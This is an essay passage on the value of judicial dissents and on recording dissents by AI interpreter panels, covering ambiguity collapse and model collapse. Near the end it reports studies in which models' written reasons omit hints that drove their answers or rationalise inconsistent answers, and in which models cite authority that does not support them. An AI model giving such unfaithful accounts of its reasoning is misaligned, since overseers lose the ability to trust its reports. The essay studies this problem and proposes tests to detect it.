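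Justice Harlan Fiske Stone was the only dissenter in 1940 when the Supreme Court allowed schools to force children to salute the flag against their religion. In 1942 three justices from the majority said in another case that they had been wrong. A lower court then refused to follow the 1940 decision, pointing out that four of the seven remaining justices who had taken part in it had publicly called it unsound. The lower court could count them only because they had published their views. The Supreme Court agreed in 1943, only three years after Stone's dissent, but on a broader ground than his. It held that the state may not force anyone to profess a belief, whether or not their objection is religious.

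In *Betts v. Brady* (1942), a trial judge had refused a farmhand's request for a lawyer to defend him against a robbery charge, though he couldn't afford one himself. The Supreme Court held six to three that states had to provide lawyers only in special circumstances. Justice Hugo Black argued in dissent that the Constitution's guarantee of a lawyer, which applied to federal trials, bound the states as well. As a fallback, he argued that the defendant should have had a lawyer even under the majority's test of fundamental fairness. In 1963 Black wrote the unanimous opinion in *Gideon v. Wainwright* that overruled *Betts*, and he relied on the fallback. He kept the majority's test and changed only the result, so justices who rejected his broader theory could join.

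A German example shows why the competing rule can matter more than the vote on the result. A Frankfurt court hearing a trading company's case asked Germany's constitutional court whether European Community rules violated German fundamental rights. In 1974, five judges claimed the power to review such rules as long as the Community lacked a written catalogue of rights, but they found no violation. Three dissenters, including Rupp, would have dismissed the case. They argued that the court had no such power and that the European court already protected fundamental rights. In 1986 the court unanimously decided to stop using the power as long as European protection stayed equivalent. Mayer points out that the dissenters had already cited the European ruling at the core of the 1986 decision. But the court kept the power in reserve, which the dissenters would not have done.

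A dissent can also help the side it opposes. Epstein and colleagues note that dissenters may exaggerate a majority opinion's reach to emphasize the harm it will do. In 2013 Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting from a decision on federal recognition of same-sex marriages, warned that its reasoning would also defeat state bans on them. Within months a federal judge in Utah agreed with his interpretation and struck down the state's ban.

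### How often dissents win

Lawyers remember the dissents that later prevailed, such as Harlan's in *Plessy*. Two years after *Plessy*, Harlan joined a dissent arguing that a man born in San Francisco to Chinese parents was not an American citizen. The legal scholar Gabriel Chin has criticized Harlan's admirers for overlooking this side of his record.

David Schultz, a political scientist, counted 25,544 Supreme Court opinions and judgments after oral argument between 1789 and 2020, and 145 times the court overruled its own constitutional precedents, or about half a percent. Even if only a quarter of the decisions drew a dissent and every overruling adopted one, just 2 percent or so of the divided decisions would have had a dissent later adopted. The rate for constitutional dissents alone must be higher, since the 25,544 include many cases on other areas of law.

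Overruling is also a narrow measure of success. A later court can limit a precedent without overruling it, and a legislature can adopt the dissenter's view. In 2007 Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented from a ruling that set a strict deadline for unequal-pay claims. She invited Congress to correct it, and Congress did so in 2009. Citations are an incomplete measure too. Later opinions rarely cite dissents, but Raffaelli reports that in Hungary dissents often influenced later constitutional rulings that never mentioned them. Other dissents succeed before publication, when the majority changes its draft and the dissenter withdraws the opinion.

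Even when a later court adopts a dissent, that doesn't prove the dissent was right, because the new judges may simply prefer it. Dissents are worth keeping because a court can't tell in advance which few it will need, and published opinions are easy to store.

### Authority, certainty and pressure on judges

One objection is that dissents weaken a court's authority, especially when the court is new or expects resistance. Unanimity didn't bring quick obedience to *Brown*, though people often cite the case as an example of unanimity's value. Ten years after the decision, only about 1 percent of black children in the former Confederate states attended school with white children.

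Experiments give the objection some support. James Zink, James Spriggs and John Scott found in 2009 that people were more willing to accept a Supreme Court decision when they read that it was unanimous, even if they disliked the result. Michael Salamone's 2014 experiments suggest that this depends on the issue. On prominent issues, a dissent could make the losing side more accepting, perhaps because it showed that the court had considered their arguments. Governments may react differently from the public. Daniel Naurin and Øyvind Stiansen (2020) found that states complied less with divided human-rights judgments than with unanimous ones, though divided cases may also be harder to comply with. None of these studies tested a panel of AI interpreters. People might take a 5–4 split among models as a sign that the question is hard or that the models are unreliable.

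A second objection is that people need to know what the law is. Dissents can make a ruling look provisional, and many concurrences can obscure what the court held. But a judgment can also be unclear when judges are forced to agree on it. David Edward, a former judge of the Court of Justice, compared some of its judgments to camels, after the joke that a camel is a horse designed by a committee. A majority that doesn't have to satisfy the dissenter can write a clearer opinion.

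The most serious objection concerns judges who need a government's approval to keep their jobs. Judges of the Court of Justice serve six-year terms, and if they signed their opinions, a government could punish a judge who voted against it by declining to renominate them. Evidence from other international courts suggests that this worry has some basis. Raffaelli cites studies in which judges of the International Court of Justice voted for their own country in roughly 76 to 86 percent of cases. At the European Court of Human Rights the effect looked smaller. In important judgments finding a violation, judges dissented in favor of their own country 16 percent of the time, while other judges sided with the losing country 8 percent of the time.

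Researchers could calculate those figures only because the courts published the votes. Secrecy may reduce the pressure on judges, but it also hides any bias that remains. A single long term is a better remedy because it leaves judges with no reappointment to lose. The European Court of Human Rights made this change in 2010. It doesn't remove every incentive, though, because a judge may still want another post afterwards. *Comment on Katalin Kelemen* accuses Court of Justice judges of preferring to work behind a "smoke screen" and doubts that outside pressure justifies the ban.

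The Court of Justice has a partial substitute for dissents. In many cases an *advocate general*, a member of the court who does not vote, publishes a reasoned opinion before the judges decide. When the judges reject it, the opinion preserves a rival reading without exposing anyone's vote. But the advocate general writes before the judgment, so can't answer its arguments. An AI panel could use the same arrangement, with one model publishing an opinion before the others vote.

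### When a model settles an open question

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term *ambiguity collapse* for what happens when a language model is given a term with several legitimate meanings and produces a single answer, bypassing the argument people would normally have about the meaning. Their legal example is Judge Newsom's question of whether installing a trampoline counts as landscaping. Landscaping could mean changing how land looks or maintaining its natural features, among other things. A judge would ordinarily compare the meanings and defend a choice in public, so that later courts could criticize or distinguish it. The model answered yes with a tidy explanation, but answered no just as neatly when prompted differently.

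This problem would remain even if the model predicted ordinary usage perfectly, because the most common meaning isn't the only legitimate one. Judges also settle open questions, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models differ from judges because one model can settle the same question for a huge number of people, users often treat its polished answer as final, and there is usually no identifiable author or way to appeal. A court could provide an identifiable author and an appeal, but only if it keeps a record of what the model rejected.

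The paper by Gur-Arieh and colleagues is conceptual and doesn't measure how often collapse occurs, but it cites some evidence. One study found that models offered only a few generic accounts of "democracy" and "free speech", leaving out rarer but reasonable ones. In another, He and colleagues asked a panel of models to apply the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. On the principle about humanity's benefit, the models disagreed in 85 percent of scenarios. He and colleagues wanted to tighten the rules until the disagreement went away, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues see it as a sign that reasonable people would differ too.

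So each model may settle on one reading while the panel as a whole contains several. A court that publishes only the majority's reading discards the others. It still has to decide whether the street vendor may sell newspapers, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that choosing one meaning is often necessary. But the court can also publish the other readings and its reasons for rejecting them.

### How a rival reading could disappear

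Later models may learn constitutional law partly from the rulings of earlier ones. Suppose 30 percent of models favor a rival reading, and many cases raising the same question go to panels of nine whose members vote independently. The rival reading wins 9.9 percent of the cases. If the next generation learns only from majority opinions, and favors each reading as often as those opinions adopt it, only 9.9 percent of the new models will favor the rival reading, and it will win fewer than one case in a thousand. If the new models learn from every member's opinion instead, support for the rival reading stays at 30 percent.

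The example exaggerates the speed of the loss, because real models also learn from briefs, articles and older cases. But experiments have found a similar effect. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that when each generation of a model learned from the previous generation's output, rare material disappeared first. Keeping a tenth of the original human text in the training data greatly reduced the damage to their language model. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that quality didn't collapse if developers added model-written text to the original data instead of replacing that data. Neither study tested legal readings, and a model can predict text well on average but still predict unusual views poorly.

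Ordinary post-training can narrow a model's answers too. Robert Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that training on human preferences made a model's outputs less varied than training on example answers did. Publishing dissents may therefore not be enough to ensure that future models still offer the dissenting readings. The court should also add dissents to the documents its software searches, so that a later panel sees the dissent whenever it sees the precedent. Each dissent needs a clear label, or a model may cite it as the law.

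### What the record should hold

For AI interpreters, a useful record includes more than an essay explaining why the majority was wrong. This is what one might hold for a member that thought the newspaper ordinance void:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Votes before and after discussion | Panel: 5–4 for "void", then 7–2 for "valid". This member: "void" both times. |
| Competing rule | A city may not ban newspaper sales on a sidewalk if limits on where vendors stand would keep it clear. |
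| Fallback under the majority's test | Even if the city needs only a reasonable purpose, it has shown no obstruction. |
| Passages relied on | The free-speech clause, two precedents with paragraph numbers, and the section of the ordinance that contains the ban. |
| Answer to the majority | The precedent it cites concerned food carts, which take up more space. |
| Model and settings | Exact version, date, full prompt, temperature and documents supplied. |
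| Rewording test | "Void" in 17 of 20 neutral rewordings. |

The two sealed votes show that three members gave way during the discussion. The exact model version matters because a company may change a model without changing its name. A later court can use the version, prompt and documents to run the case again if the model is still available, or to put the same question to a newer model if it isn't. If the newer model's answer matches the dissent, human judges have a reason to reconsider the precedent, but not to overrule it automatically.

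The rewording test shows whether the disagreement depends on the question's wording. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a similar method for content moderation, in which a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy and sends a case to people when the verdicts conflict. The tester should also repeat the original wording, to separate the effect of rewording from run-to-run noise. A model that chose at random would answer "void" in 17 or more of 20 trials only about once in 800 tests. If this member had answered "void" only 11 times, the court should keep the argument but shouldn't treat the vote as a firm disagreement. It should test the majority's votes too, since a 7–2 result that half the rewordings reverse is no firmer than the dissent.

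A stable dissent can still be wrong, because a model may repeat the same mistake however the question is worded. When a panel is unanimous, there is no dissent to publish, so the record should include the losing side's best argument from the briefs.

### Whether the reasons explain the vote

A model's written reasons may not describe what produced its vote. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions they gave models. When the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models paired questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o-mini did this systematically on 13 percent of the pairs, and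 the best models did so on far fewer than 1 percent.

Legal arguments may also cite authority that does not support them, as Manrique and colleagues found for nearly half the provisions their models cited.

How much this matters depends on how the court uses the dissent. A later litigant can check whether the food-cart precedent really differs from the vendor's case, and the argument is just as good regardless of what caused the model to make it. (Human judges may also write reasons that didn't influence their votes.) But a designer who wants to know why the panel split, or how the same model will vote next time, can't rely on the written reasons alone.

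The designer can test a dissent's stated reasons by changing the case. If the dissent says that a precedent was decisive, the designer removes the precedent from the documents and asks the model again several times. If the model still votes "void" as often as before, it may remember the precedent from training or have some other reason for its vote. The designer can then put in a version of the precedent altered to point the other way, and tell the model to decide only from the documents supplied. If that makes no difference either, the precedent probably didn't drive the vote, and the designer should note this beside the citation in the record.
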